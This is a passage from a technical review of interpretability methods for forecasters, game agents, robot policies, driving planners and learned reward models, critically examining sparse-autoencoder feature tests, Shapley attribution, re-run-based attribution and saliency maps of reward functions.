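| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

All 392 ablations made the forecast worse, and the largest effects were in block 11, near the middle of the encoder. Mishra concludes that the model uses every tested feature.

The last row gives a reason for doubt, because it would be strange for 200 features to matter almost equally. When Mishra removed all 200 together, the error barely changed, from 3.59 to 3.58. Mishra suggests that some features in the final block help with other kinds of data and slightly harm these forecasts, but that doesn't explain why removing any single feature should add about 2.37 to the error.

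The way the experiment removes a feature offers a simpler explanation. If $x$ is the real activation, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it and $z_j d_j$ the contribution of feature $j$, the network receives

$$\hat{x} - z_j d_j = x - (x - \hat{x}) - z_j d_j$$

This removes both the feature and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If Mishra compared the result with the untouched model, all 200 measurements include the effect of the imperfect reconstruction, and the features themselves may contribute almost nothing to them.

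The cumulative tests support the same conclusion. Their starting errors are 7.05 at block 5, 2.61 at block 11 and 3.62 at block 23. An unmodified model should have about the same error in all three cases because the data are the same, so these starting errors probably already include the effect of the reconstruction.

The study lacks two controls that would settle this question. Passing the reconstruction through with no feature removed would measure how much reconstruction alone harms performance, whichever feature is removed. Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether the network is sensitive to these features in particular or to any disturbance of that size.

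An increase in error common to all features can't explain the results at block 11, where the largest effect (38.61) is about 30 times the median. Some features there probably matter more than others, but without a comparison to random directions, it is unclear how unusual an effect that large is. Removing all 64 tested features at that block raised the error by only 22.71, less than removing the most influential one alone, so the effects are not additive.

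The evidence for the feature names is weaker. Mishra labelled features by how well their activity correlated with properties of artificial series, such as trends and sudden shifts. Only 17.2% of all features received a label. The share was highest in the final encoder block, at 59.8%, compared with 25.8% in block 11 and 4.9% in block 5. Mishra interprets this as a sign that the final block is the richest in meaning. But the share of features that were active was also highest in the final block, at 54.0%, compared with 23.3% in block 11 and 4.8% in block 5, so the differences in labelling may mostly reflect how many features the SAE was using.

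Block 11 had 1,024 features labelled as upward shifts and 45 labelled as seasonal. Mishra infers from this that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns. The inference combines labels from the whole layer with the effects of 64 of its features, and Mishra gives no label for the feature with the largest effect.

### Explaining a forecaster from outside

In *TimeSAE* (2026), Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues train an SAE on the time series themselves rather than on a model's activations, so they need only the model's inputs and outputs. The encoder turns a series into a few active concepts, and the decoder turns those concepts back into a series. To test a concept, they change its strength, decode a new series and run the model on it.

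They also prove that the method ranks concepts correctly if its errors are small enough. Suppose strengthening one concept would raise the average forecast by 5 and strengthening another would raise it by 3. If each estimate of these effects is off by less than 1, the estimates stay in the right order. It is hard to check that the errors are this small, because the true effect of changing a concept is usually unknown.

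Oublal and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one from which the model's output can be predicted. This is a weaker requirement than matching how the model computes that output, because two forecasters that always give the same output would receive the same explanation even if their internal computations were completely different.

### Random features that pass the same tests

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary language-model SAEs with partly random ones, a kind of baseline that the Chronos study lacks. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well on interpretability and editing. One version freezes the decoder, which holds each feature's direction, at random values. Another does the same with the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. The third lets the directions move slightly, but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction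 (1 means identical directions).

The third version can learn very little. The activation space has 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large nearly all directions are far apart. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of this version's features can reach a direction chosen in advance is below $10^{-315}$.

These baselines weaken the usual evidence for all three claims. To test a feature's name, one language model describes the feature from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to guess which of 100 other texts also activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5, but about 30% of features scored above 0.7 even when the encoder's weights were random and frozen.

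The researchers tested prediction by picking the single feature that best separated texts by topic, sentiment or language. The partly random SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

The causal test involves editing one fact without changing others. For example, transferring feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. A trained mask selects which features to transfer. This selection may be why random directions do well, since a large enough set of them will contain some useful combination. Predicting the effect of one feature chosen beforehand is a harder test.

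The ordinary SAEs did perform significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on prediction and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

The tests are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard benchmarks five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE came from the same language model and layer that Korznikov and colleagues mainly used. Two single runs had to differ by 0.016 on the naming score, or 0.035 on single-feature prediction, before the difference was reliable. The 0.03 gap in naming between ordinary and partly random SAEs is therefore small but real, while the 0.03 gap in prediction could be noise.

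Two other benchmarks delete features and measure the effect on simple classifiers. They had a more basic fault, because at some settings their scores fell as the SAE trained for longer. The most reliable benchmark uses 113 datasets, up from five in the original version, but Chanin found that even this one did poorly at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

### A game agent that has to guess the rule

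With a small artificial task, researchers can know in advance which concepts to look for in a game agent. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent sorts nine objects into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The correct bucket for every shape depended on which of two rules applied. Triangles, for instance, belonged in bucket 3 under one rule and bucket 2 under the other. The agent wasn't told which rule applied, so it typically tried one and switched to the other if the game rejected the move.

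Tan and colleagues trained an SAE on the agent's activations at the moments when it chose a move. For each shape and each bucket, they collected the features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that the agent was choosing that shape or bucket in at least 80% of the cases where the feature fired. At least one such feature fired in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all the decisions involving a given bucket.

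These groups were less selective than the individual features in them. When any feature in a bucket's group fired, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each feature added its own false positives.

Some individual features each matched a strategy. One fired when the agent opened a game by sending a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected of a guess between two rules. Another fired when the agent sent squares to bucket 2, which was consistently correct.

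The training method helps to produce such matches. The SAE had to predict the agent's scores for its possible actions as well as reconstruct the activations, so we would expect its features to track the chosen bucket. The dictionary also has more than 8,700 features for activations of 256 numbers, and there are only eight concepts to match. Korznikov and colleagues found good matches by chance in this situation, but Tan and colleagues report no random baseline.

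They also did not change any feature during play. After a rejected triangle, for example, they could have suppressed the features for bucket 3 and checked whether the agent still switched to it. Without such a test, the features show that information about the strategy is present, but not that the agent uses it in this form.

### Predicting when a robot will fail

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and output movements for a robot arm. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open policy of this kind, which succeeded in 51.6% of 500 attempts across ten simulated tasks. They trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome of an attempt from either an early layer's activations or that layer's SAE features.

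Over all moments in the held-out attempts, SAE features and raw activations did about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.81 and 0.80, respectively.

A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover, so Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states, let the policy continue from each several times, and located the point after which it almost never succeeded. Before that point, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. At a low threshold, the alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful attempts. At a high threshold, it caught 33% of failures in time and went off in 14% of successful attempts.

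Part of this success may come from recognizing the task. OpenVLA completed a task with two moka pots in only 12% of attempts and a task with a book in 80%, so a classifier that could tell the two tasks apart would beat chance without detecting anything wrong.

Of the 30 attempts that most strongly activated one feature, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. When the feature was active, the arm was usually almost motionless near an object. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what happened as the activation of such features rose, then tested the descriptions on new clips. The descriptions identified the right clips with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. But one description, of an open gripper approaching a pot, scored 0.42, below chance.

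The stalled-arm feature can be named and predicts failure, but it may only detect that the arm has already stopped. Rogers and colleagues present the events they describe as possible causes of failure, but only an intervention could confirm this.

### Removing and amplifying features in a robot policy

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) intervened on OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They first replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without removing any feature. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. At layer 31, near the output, it fell to 34.8%. For π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% at every tested layer.

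The difference probably comes from how the policies produce movements. OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose a different one, and these errors build up from step to step. Failed attempts typically ended with the arm standing still. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy stayed stuck. π0.5 generates continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better. The 0.1% that the SAE missed therefore contained something OpenVLA needed to control the robot.

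Jin and colleagues kept this error out of their main experiment by adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the real activation. Removing feature $j$ then gives $x - z_j d_j$, without the extra term that appears in the Chronos study.

They chose features by how they behaved at key moments, which they located from the gripper's path alone. An algorithm found the fewest points that approximate the path when joined by straight lines, and they grouped similar points across attempts into events such as a grasp or a release. One ranking favoured features whose activity changed sharply at these events. Another favoured features with high average activity over the whole task. The table gives success rates after removing single features, averaged over the top few in each ranking:

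| Policy and layer | No removal | Changes at events | High average activity | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action part, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

The OpenVLA result is good evidence that the event features matter. Random features alone would not be a fair control, because removing a strongly active feature makes a bigger change than removing a weak one. But removing the features with high average activity caused a drop of only 4.5 percentage points, so the size of the change can't explain the 19.2-point drop from removing the event features.

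Many of these features probably serve manipulation in general rather than particular events, because removing a feature harmed the tasks it was selected for and other tasks almost equally. In the action part of π0.5, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from succeeding at all. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as a sign that the ranking had found features for specific events.

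Amplifying features changed how the robot did a task without making it fail. Setting one feature in the action part of π0.5 to 1.5 times its normal strength made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and all 20 attempts succeeded. Amplifying another raised the lift by 6.1 cm, and all 30 attempts succeeded. The second feature came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the event ranking.

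When a real robot was told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in a late layer moved the arm farther from the correct chips. Earlier layers gave noisier results, and reliably controlling which colour the robot approaches remains an open problem.

### Names tested on new episodes

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tested the names, predictions and causal effects of the same features. In earlier work they describe, Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. The rest fired only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging the activations of all image patches and words before training the SAE, and they trained their own SAE on each patch and word separately.

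They also replaced human labelling with a fixed rule. The names came from a list of concepts that the simulator can check, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name counted only if it was at least 90% precise on held-out episodes. For OpenVLA, these episodes included a task not used to train the SAE or choose the names.

On OpenVLA, the same rule found no valid names when applied to individual neurons, random directions, shuffled labels or an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy. These controls test naming much more strongly than the chess and game studies did, but they don't include a partly random SAE trained on the real policy. On π0.5 in simulation, the rule also found names for some movements in the raw activations, so the SAE's advantage was smaller there.

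To test causality, researchers held single features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Holding random activation directions or other features at the same relative level barely moved the arm.

On π0.5, raising a feature named for a direction of movement pushed the arm the opposite way along the same axis. Raising the feature for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while raising random features gave 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for every activation direction that predicted this decision, including those from supervised classifiers, so they attribute it to how π0.5 encodes decisions. The feature's name correctly predicts the arm's next movement, but an engineer who raised the feature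 to produce that movement would push the arm the wrong way.

The named features also detected failures about as well as the full activations. On π0.5 in simulation, the named features had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for the full activations.

Explaining the failures was harder. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the record of active concepts, and on OpenVLA 85% to 89% of its answers to specific questions matched that record. But it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a mechanical rule using the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of concepts. On a physical robot placing a pot and then a lid on a stove, the diagnosis was right for 3 of 8 failures. The main error was confusing a failure to grasp the lid with a failure to place it, because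 features labeled as holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the robot never picked it up.

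## Attribution for robots and driving planners when actions change later inputs

A robot's movements change what its cameras see next, so a saliency map of one action can miss the inputs that determine whether the whole task succeeds.

Suppose a robot arm takes 20 steps to reach a cup, and misses if it ends more than 15 mm off centre. Hiding the cup's handle makes the arm drift 1 mm to the left at every step. Hiding a reflection that appears on the table for one step moves the arm 10 mm sideways, but the arm corrects the error on the next step. If the score is the squared change in one movement, the reflection gets 100 and the handle gets 1. Yet hiding the handle makes the arm end 20 mm off centre and miss the cup, while hiding the reflection does not change the outcome.

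An input can also affect a policy's computation without determining what the robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave four robot policies familiar simulated scenes but changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene. They applied each policy's output layer to its earlier layers and found that the new instruction changed the movements these layers predicted. But the arm still moved toward the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and toward the requested one in only 0.5% to 13.0%.

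### Credit for a turn and credit for the journey

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, divide credit among the features of a state, such as an agent's coordinates. They do this separately for the agent's choice of action and for the reward it goes on to collect. Both calculations need a rule for how the agent acts when it knows only some set $C$ of the features. Their rule averages the policy over the states the agent visits that share those features:

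$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid s') \,\big|\, s'_C = s_C\big]$$

To explain behaviour, they measure how this probability changes as more features become known. To explain performance, they let the agent act on its partial knowledge and measure the reward:

$$v_{\text{local}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here the agent follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in state $s$ and its normal policy in all other states. In a global version, the agent follows $\pi_C$ in every state.

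Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, work through an example with a car that follows road signs. Each turn costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to routes of equal length. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip. One version of the car uses only the direction on the sign, and turns at random if it can't see it:

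| Junction | Credit for the turn | Return with direction | Return without | Credit for the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

At both junctions, the sign raises the probability of the chosen turn from 0.5 to 1. An explanation of behaviour therefore can't distinguish the two signs, even though only the second affects whether the car arrives.

Explaining the state value instead doesn't solve the problem. In one of the 2023 examples, an agent on a four-square grid always moves north, and the squares have values of 8, 8, 9 and 9. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so the row gets a credit of −0.5. But the agent would move north and collect 8 whether or not it knew its row, so knowing the row doesn't affect its performance.

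Averaging over visited states avoids feeding the network impossible inputs, a constant problem with grey squares and blurs, but it can credit features the network ignores. In the road-sign example, each direction always appears with its own distance, so either one reveals the correct turn. The averaging rule credits direction and distance with 0.25 each for the turn, even if the car reads only the direction.

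The local version would also fail to identify the cup's handle as important. A robot rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so hiding the handle in one state causes a single 1 mm error, which the arm can correct. The global version would detect that the arm misses the cup, but wouldn't show at which stage of the reach the handle mattered.

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets to consider, and explaining performance requires estimating a return for each set in each state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to estimate these quantities. In a code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They also trained networks to explain behaviour in versions with up to 36 features, still far fewer than a camera image has, but could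 not check the accuracy of those explanations.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

Another approach trains a network to mask as much of the screen as possible without changing what the agent does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the mask should preserve the agent's reward rather than its exact action. A car may avoid the same collision whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15, so a mask that must reproduce the exact angle will keep details that don't matter for safety.

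If $m$ is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, their method minimizes

$$\big|R(s, \pi(s)) - R(s, \pi(m \odot s))\big| + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask's training objective has two terms. The first compares the rewards for the actions chosen with and without the mask, and the second keeps the mask small. The simulator provides no gradient from rewards to actions, so the mask is trained by reinforcement learning. Resetting the simulator after every step ensures that both actions start from the same state.

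The researchers tested the method in Duckietown, a driving simulator. A mask trained to preserve actions highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. A mask trained to preserve rewards mostly highlighted the right white line. The researchers then removed each line from the road in turn and let the agent drive, with 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line made little difference to the total reward, removing the left line reduced it slightly, and removing the right line reduced it sharply. This strongly supports the reward-based map, because the test changed the road itself and measured reward over whole episodes.

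It doesn't show that the action-based map was unfaithful. Yang, Wang and colleagues call the yellow line redundant, but in another test, removing it made the masked agent's actions less like the originals, and adding two more yellow lines made them more alike. The network apparently uses the yellow line to set its exact steering. The two maps serve different purposes, and Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preserving actions helps users predict what the agent will do. The reward-based map also depends on the reward formula, which is outside the network, so changing the formula could change the map even if the agent's weights stayed the same.

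Matching the reward for one step doesn't capture delayed effects either. Duckietown rewards speed and lane position at every step, but most frames in an Atari game earn nothing whatever the agent does, so they provide little signal for learning the mask. The researchers also describe a version that sums rewards over several steps, but it masks only the first observation, so it would probably miss the slow drift in the cup example.

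On Atari, reward-based masks had no clear advantage over action-based masks. When agents saw only the masked screen, they averaged 2,802 in Enduro and 738 in Space Invaders with reward-based masks, and 2,755 and 740 with action-based masks. Both kinds of mask did much better than blur and gradient maps, but both were trained directly to keep the agent performing well on masked screens.

### Re-running the robot from the same start

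Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure the effect of an input on the whole task by running the task again without it. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, on 30 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated object manipulation. For each task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record one successful run and divide it into three to six phases, with boundaries where the arm's movements change. The policy plans eight movements at a time, so each boundary moves to the nearest point where the policy receives new inputs.
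2. Divide each phase into four blocks, one for each input: an outside camera, a wrist camera, the arm's sense of its own position, and the instruction. Five phases give 20 blocks.
3. Restart the simulator from the same initial state and replace the inputs in some blocks. An average image replaces a camera image, average readings replace the arm's position, and an empty string replaces the instruction.
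4. Let the robot continue to the end and record whether it succeeds.

If removing a camera image changes the robot's action, all later images come from the altered scene, not from the original recording. For example, if the missing image makes the arm knock over a bowl, the policy then has to respond to a fallen bowl.

Let $V(S)$ be the probability of success when the robot receives the real inputs only in the set of blocks $S$. Kim and Park put the blocks in a random order, restore them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the result. They repeat this with $L = 128$ orders, and the average is the block's Shapley value:

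$$\hat\phi_b = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big[V(B_\ell \cup \{b\}) - V(B_\ell)\big]$$

where $B_\ell$ is the set of blocks restored before $b$ in order $\ell$. A simpler method, leave-one-out, replaces one block at a time and keeps all the others. Suppose either camera is enough to guide the last phase. Replacing one camera does no harm, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The Shapley method gives each a score of ½, because whichever camera comes first in the order restores success.

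The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most at the start and the arm's position readings mattered more later. In the LIBERO-Goal group, the instruction was important early. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues, who replaced instructions with random sentences. On LIBERO-Goal, the success rates of their four policies fell from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%, a much larger drop than in the other groups.

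Replacing camera images with grey, blur or noise instead of an average image gave similar rankings of the blocks, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. The ranking therefore depended much less on the choice of replacement than the Atari maps did. Kim and Park describe these alternatives only for the cameras, so some of the agreement may come from treating the other two inputs the same way each time.

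### Whole tasks against single actions

Kim and Park then tested whether the top-ranked blocks decided the outcome. The deletion test replaces the top one to five blocks and measures the loss of success. The insertion test keeps only those blocks and measures how much success returns. Higher is better on both, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
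|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 [0.746, 0.861] | 0.104 [0.050, 0.163] |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 [0.743, 0.846] | 0.082 [0.035, 0.144] |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 [0.697, 0.851] | 0.017 [0.002, 0.035] |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 [0.548, 0.777] | 0.030 [0.002, 0.062] |
| Random order | 0.278 [0.228, 0.325] | 0.005 [0.001, 0.009] |

IMPACT-VLA did better than the ranking by immediate change in action. The intervals in the table overlap, but the intervals for the paired differences, which compare the methods task by task, exclude zero on both tests. Its advantage over Shapley values computed within each phase was not statistically clear, and neither was its advantage over leave-one-out on the deletion test.

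Immediate sensitivity still achieved about 74% of IMPACT-VLA's improvement over random order in the deletion test. The test also favours IMPACT-VLA, because both its ranking and the test measure final success after the same kind of replacement.

The insertion scores are low for every method. Even with the blocks that IMPACT-VLA ranked highest, the robot regained only about a tenth of the possible success. One reason may be that five blocks are too few. In a task with five phases, five blocks can supply one input per phase, and the policy may need a camera and the arm's position at the same time. Kim and Park do not report the best score that any five blocks could achieve, so we can't tell from the test whether the ranking is poor or the policy needs most of its inputs.

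They also report that when an early block was missing, the contribution of some later blocks to success rose 3.3-fold, from 0.025 to 0.082. But they had selected these pairs because the later block mattered more without the early one, so the direction of the result follows from the selection. A fairer test used new combinations of the other blocks for 38 of the strongest pairs. The average interaction was −0.066, with an interval from −0.106 to −0.029, so some later blocks do seem to compensate for missing early ones.

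The phase boundaries stay at the same times in every run. If a missing image slows the arm, the arm may still be reaching for the bowl when the grasping phase is set to begin, and the method would then credit the wrong phase. The blocks also cover entire images, so they show when a camera matters but not which object the robot needs to see.

Single-action maps can show the object and may also help predict later performance. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately exclude the effects of an altered action on later inputs. They blur random parts of recorded images, measure the squared change in the next action, and calculate the share of the resulting saliency that falls on the background. They report that this share predicts how well robot policies cope with new conditions.

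### Attribution for a planned path

A driving planner outputs a path covering several future moments, so an attribution can go beyond a single steering command without re-running anything. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, studied three planners that use six cameras: BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. They divide all six images into small regions and look for a set $S$ that scores highly on

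$$F(S) = \lambda_1\lVert \hat y_{\text{without } S} - \hat y\rVert_2 - \lambda_2\lVert \hat y_{\text{only } S} - \hat y\rVert_2$$

where $\hat y$ is the original path. A good set changes the path a lot when it is missing and nearly reproduces the path on its own. If both weights are 1, removing $S$ moves the path by 4 units and keeping only $S$ moves it by 1, the score is 3.

Trying every set would take too long, so the method first combines neighbouring regions into groups and repeatedly adds the group that raises the score most. It then ranks the regions within each group in the same way. A region's saliency is the amount it added to the score.

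The researchers tested this on 1,000 random samples from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They compared it with RISE, which uses random masks, and with EAGLE, which searches all the regions without grouping them. Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better:

| Planner | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
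| BridgeAD | Grouped search | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | Grouped search | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | Grouped search | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |

Grouped search was much faster than EAGLE and usually almost as good. The paper describes grouped search's results as much closer to EAGLE's than to RISE's on every measure, but its insertion score on UniAD was closer to RISE's. Grouped search and EAGLE have an advantage over RISE in this comparison because they directly optimize how the path changes when regions are removed or restored.

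To predict planning errors, Yang, Liu and colleagues reduced each map to three numbers: how concentrated the saliency was overall, how widely it spread within each image, and how unevenly it fell across the cameras. They suspected that a planner relying on a small area or a single camera would be more fragile. They fitted simple statistical models on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the rest:

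| Measure on new scenes | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with path error | 0.298 | 0.322 | 0.343 |
| Collision AUROC from saliency | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| Collision AUROC from the layout of objects | 0.605 | 0.552 | 0.599 |

Saliency predicted collisions better than the number and arrangement of visible objects did, so it captured more than how crowded the scene was. The 10% of samples with the highest predicted error included 40% to 42% of the 10% with the highest actual error, which is about four times as many as random selection would include but still less than half. Using RISE maps on the full set of scenes lowered the collision AUROC from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.73, so the more faithful maps were also more useful for prediction.

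No car drove these paths, so the path error is the distance from the route the human driver took, and a different route may be just as safe. A "collision" means that the planned path overlaps an object's recorded position, although in real traffic another driver might have braked. As with the SAE features that predicted robot failures, predicting an error well doesn't show that changing the planner's reliance on a region would prevent it.

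### The cost of running the task again

For $N$ blocks, Kim and Park's method needs $128 \times (N+1)$ runs. A task with 20 blocks takes 2,688 runs, and all 30 tasks take about 78,000 for one kind of replacement. Exact Shapley values for 20 blocks would require estimating the success rate for more than a million combinations. On a physical robot, the 2,688 runs would take about 45 hours if each run took a minute, including the time to put the objects back.

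The runs must also start from the same state, or differences in the starting position could be mistaken for effects of the missing input. A simulator can restore a saved state exactly, but a person putting objects back on a table can do so only approximately, and nobody can recreate a moment of city traffic. Recorded drives can't replace a rerun, because they contain only the images from the route the car took.

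A learned world model could generate the missing images. But the world models in *WorldFailBench* usually understated the harm from small changes, and a model that does this could make an essential input look unimportant.

Gradient-based estimates take less compute, but they are not equally reliable for every policy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with the effects of replacing internal activations. The two matched closely for the policy GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, especially in its early layers.

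Researchers can re-run the task less often by finding candidates with a faster method and using re-runs only to test them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) does this with SAE features, accepting a feature as a mechanism only if interventions during complete runs confirm its effect. Testing one specific claim can be practical even on a physical robot. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with changed instructions in six real scenes, where π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

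## Saliency maps of learned reward functions

A policy trained well on the wrong reward will pursue the wrong thing effectively. A reward model can learn the wrong reward from demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of attempts. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) tested whether saliency maps can reveal what such a model rewards.

### Why inspect the reward as well as the policy

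Michaud and colleagues argue for examining a learned reward model before training a policy on it. In their example, a car learns a reward by watching people drive. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the reward model may learn to reward braking when the indicator is on, regardless of what is happening on the road.

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Bad behavior may come from the reward or from the policy's training, and a policy can behave well even when the reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

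Michaud and colleagues also argue that goals are often simpler than the means of reaching them. A passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that a friend driving to the airport will get there, but not which turns the friend will take. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable. But their argument is about the goal people have in mind, and their own experiments show that a network trained to reproduce a simple goal may learn something stranger.

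### Gradients over a whole transition

A policy's input is a state, while a reward model's input can be a whole transition. Michaud and colleagues therefore take the gradient

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial (s, a, s')}$$

which gives separate saliency scores for the old state, the action and the new state. They used this for small grids, where single pixels matter. For Atari, where objects cover blocks of pixels, they used the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and measured the change in predicted reward. They also fed the networks handmade transitions to test what the maps suggested.

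They also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, but report only that these performed poorly in their setting. They give no maps or scores, so it is unclear whether the methods were unfaithful to the networks or produced maps that were hard to read.

The researchers fitted these reward models directly to the true reward on transitions from an expert policy, without using human preferences. This should give more accurate models than noisy human judgments would, so the experiments test the interpretability tools under favourable conditions.

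### A reward for making the goal disappear

In the first experiment, an agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent received a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The environment's code computes the reward by checking whether the agent in $s'$ covers a goal that was visible in $s$, so the researchers expected both frames to matter. But the gradients were far larger for $s'$ than for $s$.

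They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. When the agent covers the goal, the goal is no longer visible, so the network could output 0 if it sees a goal in $s'$ and 1 if it doesn't. Three handmade transitions tested this guess:

| Handmade transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
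| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. The second also rules out another shortcut that might fit an expert's play, rewarding the agent for being in either corner. The third shows that the guessed rule is incomplete, since the output seems to fall further when more goals are visible.

The map showed only which frame mattered. The researchers used their knowledge of how the game draws its objects to infer a rule, and they needed the handmade transitions to check the rule.

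They then put goals in both corners. The reward model now gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values at other times. Policies trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one.

The wrong rule could hurt an agent's performance in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward. They did not train an agent in such an environment.

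### The ball and the score display

For Breakout and Seaquest, the reward models took four stacked frames as input and predicted 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. The ball was usually the most salient object in Breakout. In Seaquest, the score display was the most consistently salient region. Amidar's score display had also stood out in that agent's heat maps.

The difference comes from when each game updates its score display. Seaquest updates the score in the same frame that earns the reward, so a network only has to detect that some digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help. When the researchers removed the display without retraining the models, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier, which confirmed that the maps had correctly shown which model depended on the score.

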